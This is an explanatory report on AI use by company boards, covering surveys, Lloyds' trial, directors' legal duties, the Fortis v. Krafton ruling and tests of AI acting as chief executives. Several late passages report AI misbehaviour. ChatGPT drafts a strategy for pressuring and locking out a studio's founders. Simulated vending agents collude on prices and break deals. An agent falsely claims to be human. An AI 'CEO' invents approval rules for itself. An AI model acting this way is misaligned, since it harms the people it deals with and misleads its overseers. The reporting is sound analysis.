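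The only evidence for these simulated opponents and colleagues comes from interviews, and nobody has measured how common they are. In OnBoard's survey, half of respondents said AI had made preparing board materials more efficient, but only 14 per cent said it had improved scenario planning and 7 per cent said it had strengthened risk oversight.

### Minutes and deadlocks

Writing or cleaning up minutes is almost as common as summarising papers, at 53 per cent of AI-using directors in OnBoard's survey and 71 per cent on non-profit boards. OnBoard calls it the lowest-stakes use, which was fair when people rarely reread minutes, but OnBoard's and Diligent's assistants now use old minutes to answer directors' questions. If an AI-written draft records a tentative agreement as a firm decision and nobody corrects it, the mistake can reappear in briefings for years.

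The boldest reported use is to break a deadlock, which is usually the chair's job. McEnteggart told Birchall that some boards have reportedly done this, but her account is second-hand and she named none of them. The AI system may only have supplied an argument that changed a director's mind. But if the directors had agreed beforehand to accept its answer, or a British chair had used a casting vote to follow it, the system would have decided the matter without having a vote, which is more authority in practice than anyone has shown SKAI to have.

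### The board bot at Lloyds

In April 2026 The Times reported that Lloyds Banking Group had begun using an AI agent in its boardroom. Birchall calls the bank the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge doing this. Others may have done the same without announcing it.

Board Intelligence supplied the AI agent in Lloyds's trial and trained it to advise on cybersecurity, sustainability, financial analysis, and mergers and acquisitions. Executives and directors use it to review confidential material, plan agendas, analyse subjects before important meetings and check their decisions for bias. Quinn reports in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* that, unlike a public chatbot, it runs in a controlled environment with strict limits on who can see sensitive material. For now, its main users are executives who report to the board and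 use it to prepare for meetings.

Lloyds describes its use of AI in the boardroom more modestly than the headlines do. Nicola Putland, its corporate governance director, told Retail Banker International that the bank saw "real potential" for AI to support boardroom decisions if people used it carefully. She said the bank was "trialling AI tools" to prepare better for discussions, through faster analysis and a wider range of perspectives. She did not mention reducing bias or any decision that the agent had changed.

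Pippa Begg, who runs the agent's supplier, Board Intelligence, made larger claims for it. She said it could reduce human bias in decisions such as acquisitions and help assess the performance of executives and employees. Later, she said, directors might use it on laptops during meetings, where it could interrupt to disagree or warn them that they were falling into a trap. She thought giving AI a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap". Quinn wrote that the agent could soon take a non-voting seat at the table, but Putland's statement contains no such plan.

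The trial also suits the image Lloyds wants, since the bank is trying to become "the UK's biggest fintech". Lloyds credits generative AI with £50 million of value in 2025 and aims for £100 million in 2026. Those figures cover the whole bank, so they don't measure how useful the agent is to the board.

Few other companies have disclosed anything comparable. International Holding Company has published some of its AI observer's recommendations, which Lloyds has not done. Megan Pantelides of Board Intelligence told Chandler that Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi, has an AI member on its investment committee. International Holding Company and Mubadala are both in the region whose boards ranked furthest ahead in using AI in Board Intelligence's survey, according to The National (2026). The Austrian company Giesswein let researchers bring AI into its executive meetings. Bana and Julka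 report that the AI enriched the discussions by encouraging executives to consider alternatives, though the trial also showed the limits of such tools.

### Confidential papers in public tools

Board papers can contain takeover plans, legal advice and executives' pay. In OnBoard's survey, 58 per cent of respondents used ChatGPT for board work, 53 per cent used Microsoft's Copilot, and 8 per cent used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. OnBoard warns that consumer chatbots train on whatever people upload unless the user changes a setting. It concludes that there is a more than 90 per cent chance that several directors on a typical board have recently put their papers through a consumer tool.

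The survey does not support that number. OnBoard reports which tools people used, but not whether they used them through a private account or a company one with stronger protection. Only 54 per cent of the directors who used AI summarised papers with it. The share of respondents who said that confidence in board security had improved over the past year fell from 61 to 46 per cent, which OnBoard reports as a 15-point fall in confidence itself. Both exaggerations favour OnBoard, which sells a secure alternative, though the danger is real.

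Directors do not seem to rank leaks through unapproved AI very high among their companies' risks. Only 5 per cent of respondents to a survey by Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute listed such a leak among the biggest. At 42 per cent of the public companies in Deloitte's survey, boards or committees had discussed the risks of unapproved tools, and the same share used technical controls such as watermarks or download limits. Among companies worth more than 10 billion dollars, 41 per cent had no specific measures, compared with 29 per cent of mid-sized companies.

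Some boards have banned AI software. Anthony Goodman of the recruitment firm Korn Ferry described an S&P 500 company that had switched off the AI features in its board portal, the program that directors use to receive their papers. According to Korn Ferry's experts, most directors also have no access to their company's own secure AI. These restrictions could backfire, because a director with 400 pages to read by Monday may use the chatbot on her phone instead.

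### Errors, policies and a shared model

Errors in summaries are harder to count than leaks, because directors who read only the summary would not notice most of them. In OnBoard's survey, 14 per cent of respondents said unreliable output had harmed their board's effectiveness. Omissions may matter more than false statements. For example, a summary of an acquisition paper can be right about the price and the strategy but leave out a pending lawsuit mentioned on page 60. Guidance from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance says that a summary does not replace reading the papers. Reading them may also matter for a director's duty of care. Only 8 per cent of the public companies in Deloitte's survey expected directors to have a human check AI output or to verify it against its sources.

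In the same survey, 51 per cent of public companies and 73 per cent of private ones had no policy on directors' use of AI. Among public companies, 28 per cent had guidance on confidentiality, 26 per cent on which tools directors may use, and 21 per cent on legal matters and record-keeping. OnBoard found that 6 per cent of boards enforced a policy with signatures and regular reviews.

OnBoard calls a written policy the best predictor of effectiveness in its data. Of respondents whose boards enforced one, 88 per cent said the board had become more effective over the past year, compared with 55 per cent of those whose boards had none. But only 32 respondents were in the first group, they rated their own boards, and OnBoard concedes that such boards tend to be larger or better resourced. A well-run board is likely to write policies and do much else well, so the comparison is weak evidence that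 the policy itself helps.

Training on AI is more common than rules about it. In Deloitte's survey, 77 per cent of public companies had briefed their boards on AI in the previous six months, usually through management, so directors often learn about the technology from the people they supervise. This training does not seem to have been enough so far. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Our annual Boardroom Bellwether report* (2026) surveyed more than 300 governance professionals, and only 6.5 per cent rated their board's AI capability as strong.

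Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, worries that AI could become a new source of groupthink. If nine directors ask the same model for the weaknesses in a proposed acquisition, most of them may arrive with the same few points and mistake the overlap for independent agreement. Diligent's simulated activist and cyber expert could have the same problem if one model plays both. Using several models reduces the risk, and directors in OnBoard's survey who used AI had an average of 2.68 tools.

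The usual remedy for leaks makes this problem worse. OnBoard advises boards to choose one secure system for their most sensitive work and train every director to use it. This protects the papers, but every director then gets advice from the same system. If managers also used it to draft the proposal, its blind spots could affect both the paper and the directors' questions about it. A board could easily reduce the risk by asking directors to write down their own concerns before they consult the software, but none of the policies listed in Deloitte's survey deals with the problem.

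## How far may human directors follow an AI's advice?

Human directors may take an AI system's advice on any subject, and may follow it every time, provided they decide for themselves each time. Lawyers call this reliance, and the law protects directors who relied sensibly on a source that turned out to be wrong. Directors who let the system decide have delegated the decision, which the law restricts much more tightly. Courts developed these rules for human advisers, so anyone who applies them to software has to argue by analogy. Petrin (2026) finds that AI does not yet transform the system of fiduciary duties, but that the details of directors' AI-related duties "remain unsettled".

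### Taking advice or handing over the decision

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, buy the same system for scoring possible acquisitions. Alder's directors read each score, question the managers about it and sometimes vote against it. Birch's directors resolve in advance to buy any company that scores above 80, and then approve each purchase without discussion. Both boards vote unanimously for a deal that scored 85. Alder's board relied on the system, while Birch's delegated the decision to it, although the minutes of the two meetings might look identical.

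Large companies depend on delegation, and the law allows it within limits. According to the official notes to Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others, "whether by delegation or otherwise", unless the company's constitution authorises it. Section 198D of Australia's Corporations Act is more permissive, letting directors delegate any of their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", unless the constitution provides otherwise. The directors remain responsible for what the delegate does, unless they had good grounds to think the delegate was reliable and competent.

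Software is not a person, so section 198D does not let an Australian board delegate to it. The board can delegate to a treasurer who uses software to invest the company's spare cash overnight, and the law would treat the investments as the treasurer's. Birch's directors would find this harder to do for acquisitions. They could appoint an employee to buy any company that scored above 80, but they would have to show why they thought an employee with no discretion was competent to judge companies.

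### Is software an expert?

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, as quoted by Shareholder Forum (2014), makes directors "fully protected in relying in good faith" on information and opinions from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely on "any other person" if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care. The law firm study *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2010) says the section encourages directors to take expert advice, and argues that it should protect even directors with a personal stake in the decision.

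An AI system does not meet the test in section 141(e) because it is not a "person", a term that in Delaware's statutes covers individuals and organisations but not software. A director who relies on a chatbot's advice about a merger therefore gets no protection from the section, however good the advice. The director is not automatically liable, because the section is only a defence. Without it, a court would ask whether the director took enough care overall.

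Boards can recover most of the protection by relying on an officer or adviser who uses the software, rather than on the software itself. Directors are relying on an officer if the chief financial officer runs a valuation with AI, checks it and presents it, and on the bank if an investment bank uses AI to prepare its opinion. This works only if the officer or adviser can vouch for the result. If the chief financial officer has told the directors that she doesn't know where a figure came from, they can hardly believe it lies within her competence.

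The software's supplier is a legal person and could in principle be the expert, but many suppliers' contracts deny that the output is professional advice. The company would also have to show that it chose the supplier carefully. With a human expert, that means checking qualifications and conflicts of interest. The nearest equivalent for software would be testing it on past deals with known results and checking whether the supplier gains from a particular answer.

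Justia's *Liability of directors and committee members as to dividends or stock redemption* (2020) reproduces a provision that applies the same wording to directors who decide that the company can afford a dividend. Reliance matters more there than almost anywhere else, because Delaware makes directors personally liable for an unlawful dividend even if they were only negligent, and a company's charter cannot excuse them. A board that used AI to calculate how much it could pay would be wise to have an accountant confirm the amount.

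### Smith v. Van Gorkom

For most other decisions, Delaware courts defer to directors under the business judgment rule. Directors lose that deference if they failed to inform themselves before deciding, but the failure must amount to gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

The leading case is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar company Trans Union, arranged to sell it for 55 dollars a share, well above the market price. The directors approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by Van Gorkom. They had no valuation of the company and had not read the merger agreement. The court found them grossly negligent by three votes to two, even though the price may have been good.

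The directors argued that Van Gorkom's talk was a report on which they could rely under section 141(e). The court rejected this because Van Gorkom knew little about the agreement he was describing, and held that directors must rely on reports in good faith and not blindly. An AI valuation that no one has examined has a similar defect, since the person presenting it cannot vouch for its contents, though it would still give a board more information than Trans Union's directors had.

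Since 1986 Delaware has let companies excuse their directors, in the charter, from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Directors who follow a bad AI recommendation in good faith will therefore seldom pay damages themselves, although a court can still block a deal before it closes. Since 2022 charters have been able to excuse senior officers too, but not from claims brought on the company's behalf. A chief executive who carelessly follows a chatbot's advice therefore runs a larger financial risk than the outside directors who approve the result.

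### Stricter tests in Britain, Australia and Germany

Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a British director to "exercise independent judgment". RPC's *Oscars 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide to directors' duties that uses films as examples, notes that directors may rely on advice if they use their own judgment to decide whether to follow it. Section 174 adds a duty of care, with a minimum standard for everyone in the role and a higher one for directors who know more. A former banker on the board would therefore have to question an AI valuation more closely than a colleague from marketing.

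Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid enormous losses while reporting large profits from what his superiors believed was almost riskless trading. When the High Court disqualified three of the bank's directors, it held that directors may delegate but must keep enough knowledge of the business to supervise those they trust. Directors who accept a model's unexplained results because those results have been good so far would be making much the same mistake, although Leeson's superiors had a person they could have questioned.

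Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act presumes that a director's reliance on information was reasonable if it came from a suitable employee, professional adviser, fellow director or committee. The director must also have acted in good faith and made an "independent assessment" of the advice. *ASIC v Healey* (2011) shows that a respectable source is not enough. The directors of the Centro property group approved accounts that listed about 1.5 billion Australian dollars of short-term debt as long-term. The Federal Court held that the directors, who knew about the debts, should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error, even though management had prepared them and a major audit firm had reviewed them.

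The directors in *Healey* complained about the volume of their papers, and the judge replied that a board can control how much information it receives. Many directors now use AI to deal with this problem. An AI summary could have helped Centro's directors if it had highlighted the debt, but one that omitted it would not have excused them, because the law expected them to study the accounts themselves.

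Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out its conditions in 2011 in a case about ISION, an internet company whose management board had followed bad legal advice on issuing shares. Board members who lack the necessary expertise can escape liability for following advice if they meet four conditions:

- the adviser was independent
- the adviser was qualified in the subject
- the board gave the adviser a full account of the company's situation and the relevant documents
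- the board checked carefully whether the advice was plausible

In 2015 the court explained that, for the plausibility check, board members should confirm that the adviser had all the necessary information, used it, and answered a layperson's likely questions without contradiction. They do not have to redo the lawyer's work. Directors can put such questions to a chatbot, which makes the fourth condition easier to meet than one might expect. But a language model's fluent answer may not describe how the model reached its conclusion, and independence is doubtful if the managers who want the deal also wrote the prompt.

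### An acquisition that no director could explain

Suppose a pump manufacturer pays 400 million dollars for a rival because an AI system values it at 520 million. The chief financial officer presents the figure to the directors, who discuss it for an hour, but neither she nor they can say which assumptions produced it. Three years later the rival is worth 150 million, and a shareholder sues.

In Delaware, the result would depend on what other evidence the board had. If it also had a conventional valuation of 380 to 450 million, based on the prices of similar companies, the AI figure would be one piece of evidence among several, and a court would almost certainly leave the decision alone. If the AI's 520 million was the only figure, the directors would be relying on an officer who could not explain it, and their position would be close to that of the directors in *Van Gorkom*. Even then, a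 standard charter clause would probably protect them from damages.

British directors would have less protection, because a claimant needs to show only ordinary carelessness and the Companies Act voids clauses that excuse directors from liability. An hour's discussion suggests that they exercised some judgment, but it is unclear what they judged if they would have rejected the price without the AI figure and had no way to test that figure. In Australia, the directors would probably lose the presumption that their reliance was reasonable, because they made no independent assessment.

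German directors would be in the weakest position, because they must prove they acted with proper care. They could argue that the *ISION* conditions concern legal advice, whereas buying a company is a business decision. Germany's version of the business judgment rule would then apply, but it would protect them only if they had reasonable grounds to think their information was adequate.

How far directors may rely on the system depends largely on what a court means by explaining a valuation. Directors cannot trace a calculation through a large neural network, just as they cannot trace a banker's instincts. But the board could ask someone to rerun the system with the rival's expected growth halved, or to try it on ten earlier acquisitions. If the value barely moved, or the system had overpriced eight of the ten, the directors would have reason to distrust it without knowing how it works. A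 board that ran such tests and recorded the results would have a much better defence in all four countries.

Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rules*, doubts that the rules on outside experts can be extended to AI, because they do not capture what is different about a system that takes part in the board's own reasoning, especially a black box whose workings people cannot inspect. But Langenbucher warns that tight regulation would deprive boards of a powerful tool, and concludes that the law first needs a new theory of how boards make decisions.

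### Fortis v. Krafton

*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a Delaware court ruling from March 2026, describes in detail how a chief executive used a chatbot's advice. The ruling concerned a broken contract, not the duty of care, so it does not settle any of the tests above, but it shows how such advice can look in court.

Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for 500 million dollars. It promised up to 250 million more, known as an earnout, depending on the studio's revenue. Krafton would pay 3.12 dollars for each dollar of revenue above 69.8 million, so the full amount would be due at about 150 million. To protect the sellers, the contract left the studio's two founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including the launch of new games. Krafton could dismiss them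 only for specified causes, such as an intentional act of dishonesty.

By May 2025 the studio was ready to release an early version of its next game, *Subnautica 2*, in August. Krafton's finance team forecast that the release would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, about twice what the team thought the studio was worth. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase of the studio and feared looking like a "pushover". He told a colleague that this would even be a breach of a director's fiduciary duty.

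#### What Kim asked and what ChatGPT answered

The colleague was Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, who also sat on the studio's board. Park told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape and that this could be disputed in a lawsuit. On 2 June she warned that if Krafton dismissed the three men for cause, it would probably still owe the earnout and would face "lawsuit and reputation risk". Kim had also involved the legal department, but the opinion quotes no advice from its lawyers on the dismissals.

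Kim then consulted ChatGPT about getting out of the earnout. It replied that the payment would be difficult to cancel, which agreed with Park's warning. Kim complained to Park about the answer and kept going. At ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a smaller payment or take over the studio. He also asked how to proceed if the negotiations failed, and ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". It advised Krafton to:

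- present the dispute to fans as a matter of quality and trust
- lock the studio out of its publishing accounts and code
- prepare legal memoranda and keep a log of all communications
- offer key staff incentives to stay and line up replacements
- combine legal and financial pressure with offers of support

The judge found that Krafton followed most of this over the next month. It took control of the studio's account on Steam, the online shop that would sell the game, and sent the founders a legal letter. It also falsely told fans, in a message on the studio's websites, that the founders were considering an invitation to return to the project. Kim had proposed that ChatGPT draft the message. When talks stalled, Krafton's head of strategy wrote that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three men. The only reason it gave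 was that they intended to release the game too early.

#### The judgment and the settlement

Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued nine days later. During the lawsuit Krafton dropped its original reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly given up most of their work and that all three men had downloaded company files. Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles for months, and the men had copied the files to protect the studio's work. Copying them was wrong, but it was not dishonest in the sense the contract required.

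The court reinstated Gill as chief executive, with authority over the game's release, and extended the earnout period by the 258 days of his absence. It did not reinstate the founders or return any of the three to the studio's board, because the contract gave them no right to board seats. The judge left the earnout amount to a second phase that never took place. According to Inven Global's *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds*, Fortis withdrew the case on 30 June 2026 after a settlement for an undisclosed sum. No appeal is publicly known.

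The game had come out in May and sold very well. *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled* (Zwiezen, 2026) reports that Krafton agreed to pay the promised bonuses in three yearly instalments and to include all the studio's current employees. Gill agreed to leave.

Kim disliked ChatGPT's first answer, as he had disliked Park's, and asked further questions until he had a plan for what he already wanted to do. A duty of independent judgment would do little to prevent this, because Kim was already using his own judgment. The requirement of good faith is more relevant, because a director who collects advice until some of it suits him is not really relying on any of it. People did this with human advisers before chatbots, but a chatbot lets them do it quickly, at little expense and apparently in private.

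### Chat records as evidence

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the one about cancelling the earnout. The court still knew what ChatGPT had told him about the earnout because he had described the answer to Park in a message, and it had the takeover plan because he had sent the plan to the head of strategy. The judge mentioned the deletion in a footnote and imposed no separate penalty for it in the opinion.

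The plan helped to show that Krafton wanted to avoid the payment and looked for reasons afterwards. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026) notes how much AI-generated evidence the judge cited. But Krafton would probably have lost even without that evidence. Executives' messages to one another revealed the same motive, and the dismissals broke the contract because none of the three men had done anything the contract counted as cause.

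A conversation with a lawyer about legal advice is normally privileged, meaning that the other side in a lawsuit cannot demand to see it. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's own exchanges with an AI tool may not be privileged if no lawyer is involved. If Kim had asked Krafton's lawyers instead, their answer might have stayed secret. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes the case as one of a growing number in which chatbot records have served as evidence against the people who wrote them.

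These records can also help a director. A log that shows her asking the AI for a deal's weaknesses, challenging its answers and checking two of them against the accounts is better proof of care than most board minutes. A log would count against her if it showed that she had uploaded the papers ten minutes before the meeting and asked how to vote.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Recent guidance mostly tells directors to understand the AI they use and record how they use it. South Africa's corporate governance code, King V, covers AI under Principle 10 and, according to IT-Online's *AI in the boardroom* (2026), requires clear accountability for the effects of AI, human oversight and the means to override a system. Elani Vogel of Loxton Forensics told IT-Online that directors who adopt a system's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the business judgment rule. In 1980,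 a South African judge took a similar view of human advice, holding that directors may rely on information but must give it due consideration and use their own judgment.

IT-Online also describes an "AI buffer", in which human experts run the system, check its output and pass on what they consider reliable. An article published by the University of Fort Hare in December 2025 supports the legal reasoning, arguing that South Africa's Companies Act lets directors delegate only to natural or legal persons. A buffer would also suit Delaware's section 141(e), which protects reliance on people. But it adds little if the experts understand the system no better than the directors do, and a small company may not be able to afford it.

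Two Italian professors want directors to face liability if they cannot show that they understood and documented the part AI played in a decision, an approach they call "informed stewardship" (Hinks 2026, *Directors 'should be liable' for AI boardroom use*). A post on Oxford Law Blogs goes further and proposes two new fiduciary duties, "AI due care" and "AI loyalty oversight". New duties may be unnecessary, since the duty of care already requires directors to understand what they rely on. Requiring documentation would change the law more, because at present a director who thought carefully but wrote nothing down may still have a good defence.

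*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a different duty, to act in the company's best interests, to companies that replace employees with AI. The paper argues that this old duty is broad enough to cover AI, although it is rarely enforced, and that its effect depends on how far a country's law requires directors to consider employees as well as shareholders. British law requires them to consider both, so if an AI system recommends closing a department, a British board has to consider the effect on employees as well as the predicted savings. The paper adds that employees have very little ability to enforce the duty, so a board that ignored them would be more likely to damage its reputation than to lose in court.

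### Could ignoring a good AI tool breach the duty of care?

If AI becomes good enough, shareholders may one day sue directors for failing to use it. Helleringer and Möslein (2025) explain the legal basis for this in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*. The business judgment rule protects informed decisions, and AI increases the amount and kinds of information a board can gather. They expect the duty to gather information to grow, and measurement and statistics to gain importance over intuition. *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that the law has long assumed directors know little about the future, an assumption that better technology may weaken.

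The American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is a loose precedent. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owner responsible, because the sets were cheap and reliable and a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A shareholder could make the same argument against a board that paid 400 million dollars for a company without spending an afternoon running the contracts through software that would have found a ruinous clause.

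The analogy has limits. The tug owner was liable for ordinary negligence, whereas a Delaware shareholder has to prove gross negligence, and a board that followed the usual practice of its time would rarely be guilty of that. An AI system's answer also depends on the model, the documents and the wording of the question, while a radio receives the same forecast whoever switches it on. After a deal failed, a claimant could try prompts until one produced a warning, then argue that the directors should have seen it.

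A duty to use AI could also make boards worse at their work. Directors who feared being sued for ignoring the software might also fear being sued for disagreeing with it, and would follow it to be safe. That would undermine the independent judgment the law demands of them. Smaller companies would have to pay for tools they might not need, and directors of any company could feel pressure to upload confidential papers.

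Directors seem unlikely to face a general duty to use AI for now, though they may well have to consider it. The paper on agentic AI treats whether, when and how a company adopts AI as part of the board's responsibility for strategy. If a board considered a tool and rejected it because of its cost or error rate, courts would respect that decision as a business judgment. A board that had never discussed using AI would find it harder to claim that protection, because it would not have made a decision.

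The risk is greater if a company already has a system and its directors ignore what it finds. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors can be liable for consciously disregarding warnings of serious wrongdoing. Suppose a bank's software reports every month that one branch is probably laundering money, and the directors read the reports and do nothing. Charter clauses that excuse carelessness would not protect them, because such conduct counts as bad faith under *Caremark*. The directors would not have to accept the software's finding, but they would need to have it investigated.

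## How well do AI systems do this work when they are tested?

The case for making directors use AI depends on how well AI does their work. Researchers have tested language models by having them play chief executives in business games, hold simulated board meetings and run small shops with real money. The best models now make a profit in some of the games. There have been more problems in the real shops, where people have often had to step in.

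### The Cambridge car-company game

The best-known test of an AI chief executive ran from February to July 2024. Hamza Mudassir and three colleagues had 344 people and GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has long since superseded, play the head of a car company. The Lowdown Blog (2024), which reposted the researchers' article from Harvard Business Review, describes the human players as students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. The game simulated the American car market with real data on sales and past prices, and accounted for economic trends and the effects of Covid-19. According to TechSpot, players had to maximise the company's market value and avoid dismissal by a virtual board for as long as possible.

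In a business simulation, GPT-4o beat the top human players on nearly every measure. According to the researchers, quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?*, it designed appealing products at low cost and passed the best student's market share and profitability three rounds ahead. But the virtual board was quicker to dismiss it, and Cambridge Judge Business School reports that it coped badly with unpredictable disruptions. This danger is familiar in business, where a company that fits its prices and factories closely to this year's demand will earn more than a cautious rival until demand collapses, and then have less to fall back on.

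Neither the students nor the bankers had experience running a car company, so the game did not compare GPT-4o with seasoned chief executives in their own industry. The researchers disclosed that their start-up had built the game. The game's virtual board was much simpler than a real one. After a bad year, a human chief executive can explain the results to the directors, ask for more time or win over the largest shareholder, but these skills count for little in a game like this.

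### Longer games in 2026

Newer simulations last longer, so early mistakes have time to compound. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each of twelve models 200,000 dollars and a simulated start-up to run for a year. The models had to manage employees, choose contracts and cope with a growing payroll and some hostile clients. Only three consistently finished with more money than they started with. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 1.27 million dollars. GLM-5 averaged 1.21 million and cost about an eleventh as much to run. Some of the other models failed because they took on too many jobs at once.

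In *CEO-Bench* (June 2026), most of the leading models struggled to run a simulated software subscription company for 500 simulated days without going bankrupt. The models worked as agents, which means they acted through software tools, and they had to work out what was happening in the company from large and unreliable databases. The strongest agents wrote programs that forecast customer losses and future cash under different scenarios. Few human chief executives could write these programs, but most could get the same forecast from their finance department.

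*CEO Arena* (September 2026) had eight models compete in the same market for 500 days. In most runs, Rule CEO, a competitor that followed a fixed policy and used no language model, replaced one of the models. It never went bankrupt and came fourth out of nine, so five of the eight models did worse on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the researchers chose the policy by searching through 75 simulated worlds, and a real chief executive can't prepare that way. A company considering an AI chief executive would still want to know whether the AI could beat a simple rule.

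Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, runs a simpler game called Vending-Bench. In the second version, each model operates a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about 63,000 dollars. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled human could. But the 63,000-dollar figure is an estimate, so it is a weaker basis for comparison than the results of people who actually played the Cambridge game.

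Andon Labs has also had models run rival vending machines on the same simulated street and email one another under pseudonyms. In a test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, 11,182 dollars, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models soon began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. A score that counts only money does not penalise price-fixing, although human managers can go to prison for it in the United States and a board is supposed to prevent it.

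Every test of this kind is a compromise between realism and ease of scoring. *Business Arena* (2026) points out that real markets have hidden information, changing conditions and no single right answer, and that a simulation without these features is easier to score but leaves out much of what makes business difficult.

### Human and AI boards on the same case

A board's work is harder to score than a chief executive's, because a good discussion does not immediately produce a profit. In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025) had human and AI boards deliberate on the same business case. The AI board was simulated by several agents playing the directors, and it could process the board papers instantly.

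The AI board did better than the humans. Director, the magazine of Britain's Institute of Directors, describes the AI board's discussion and decisions as rational and based on data, and the humans as distracted and vain by comparison. The two lead researchers, Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of Wharton, told the magazine how human directors could work with AI, but did not conclude that companies should replace their boards. Shekshnia suggested four ways AI could help, starting with narrowing the gap between what managers know and what the board knows.

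The AI board's advantage is believable, since directors are part-time and many struggle to get through their board papers. But both kinds of board worked from the same prepared case. A case study normally contains most of the facts needed to discuss it, whereas real directors may have to discover that a manager has left something out. The result is also about how well the boards deliberated, and a thorough, well-organised discussion can still end in a bad decision. Researchers could check the quality of the decisions by using old cases whose outcomes are known, but the models might have read about those outcomes in training.

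The experiment's write-up cites a poll of 500 chief executives, 94 per cent of whom believed AI could offer better advice than at least one of their directors. This is a low bar, because AI has to beat only the weakest director on each board. Chief executives are also unlikely to judge their directors neutrally, because the board can dismiss them.

A simulated board's results depend heavily on how its designers set up the members. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate boards whose members trusted AI to different degrees. The boards voted by majority on 154 proposals, some of which would hand executive authority to autonomous AI agents. The researchers assigned the members' attitudes to AI and gave every board the same analysis from an AI adviser. Anyone setting up a real AI board would also have to choose its members' attitudes. A founder could create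 six enthusiastic directors and one sceptical one, and the record would show a lively debate and a six-to-one vote that the founder had effectively decided in advance.

Tests with working executives are rarer than laboratory experiments. Stadler and Reeves (2025), in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, tested AI outside the laboratory. Their reason was that success in laboratory experiments may not carry over to executives' work, where problems shift and data is often insufficient or wrong.

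### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes in detail how an AI system ran a real business, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in early 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

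The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered Claudius 100 dollars for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that did not exist, and let people talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but offered them again within days. For part of two days, it claimed to be a human who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

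Some of these losses came from Anthropic's employees, who tried to trick the agent for fun. Ordinary office workers might have cost it less. But Andon Labs had similar trouble with its other vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its staff. The agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit.

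#### A chief executive called Seymour Cash

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item, and it expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius still could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to consult a human before every purchase.

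Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. Cash also announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. After Anthropic added Cash, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the shop gave away half as many items.

Cash was much less strict than those figures suggest. It turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to go easy on customers, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more than discounts because the shop lost the whole price. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite its chief executive, and gave more credit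 to a simple procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

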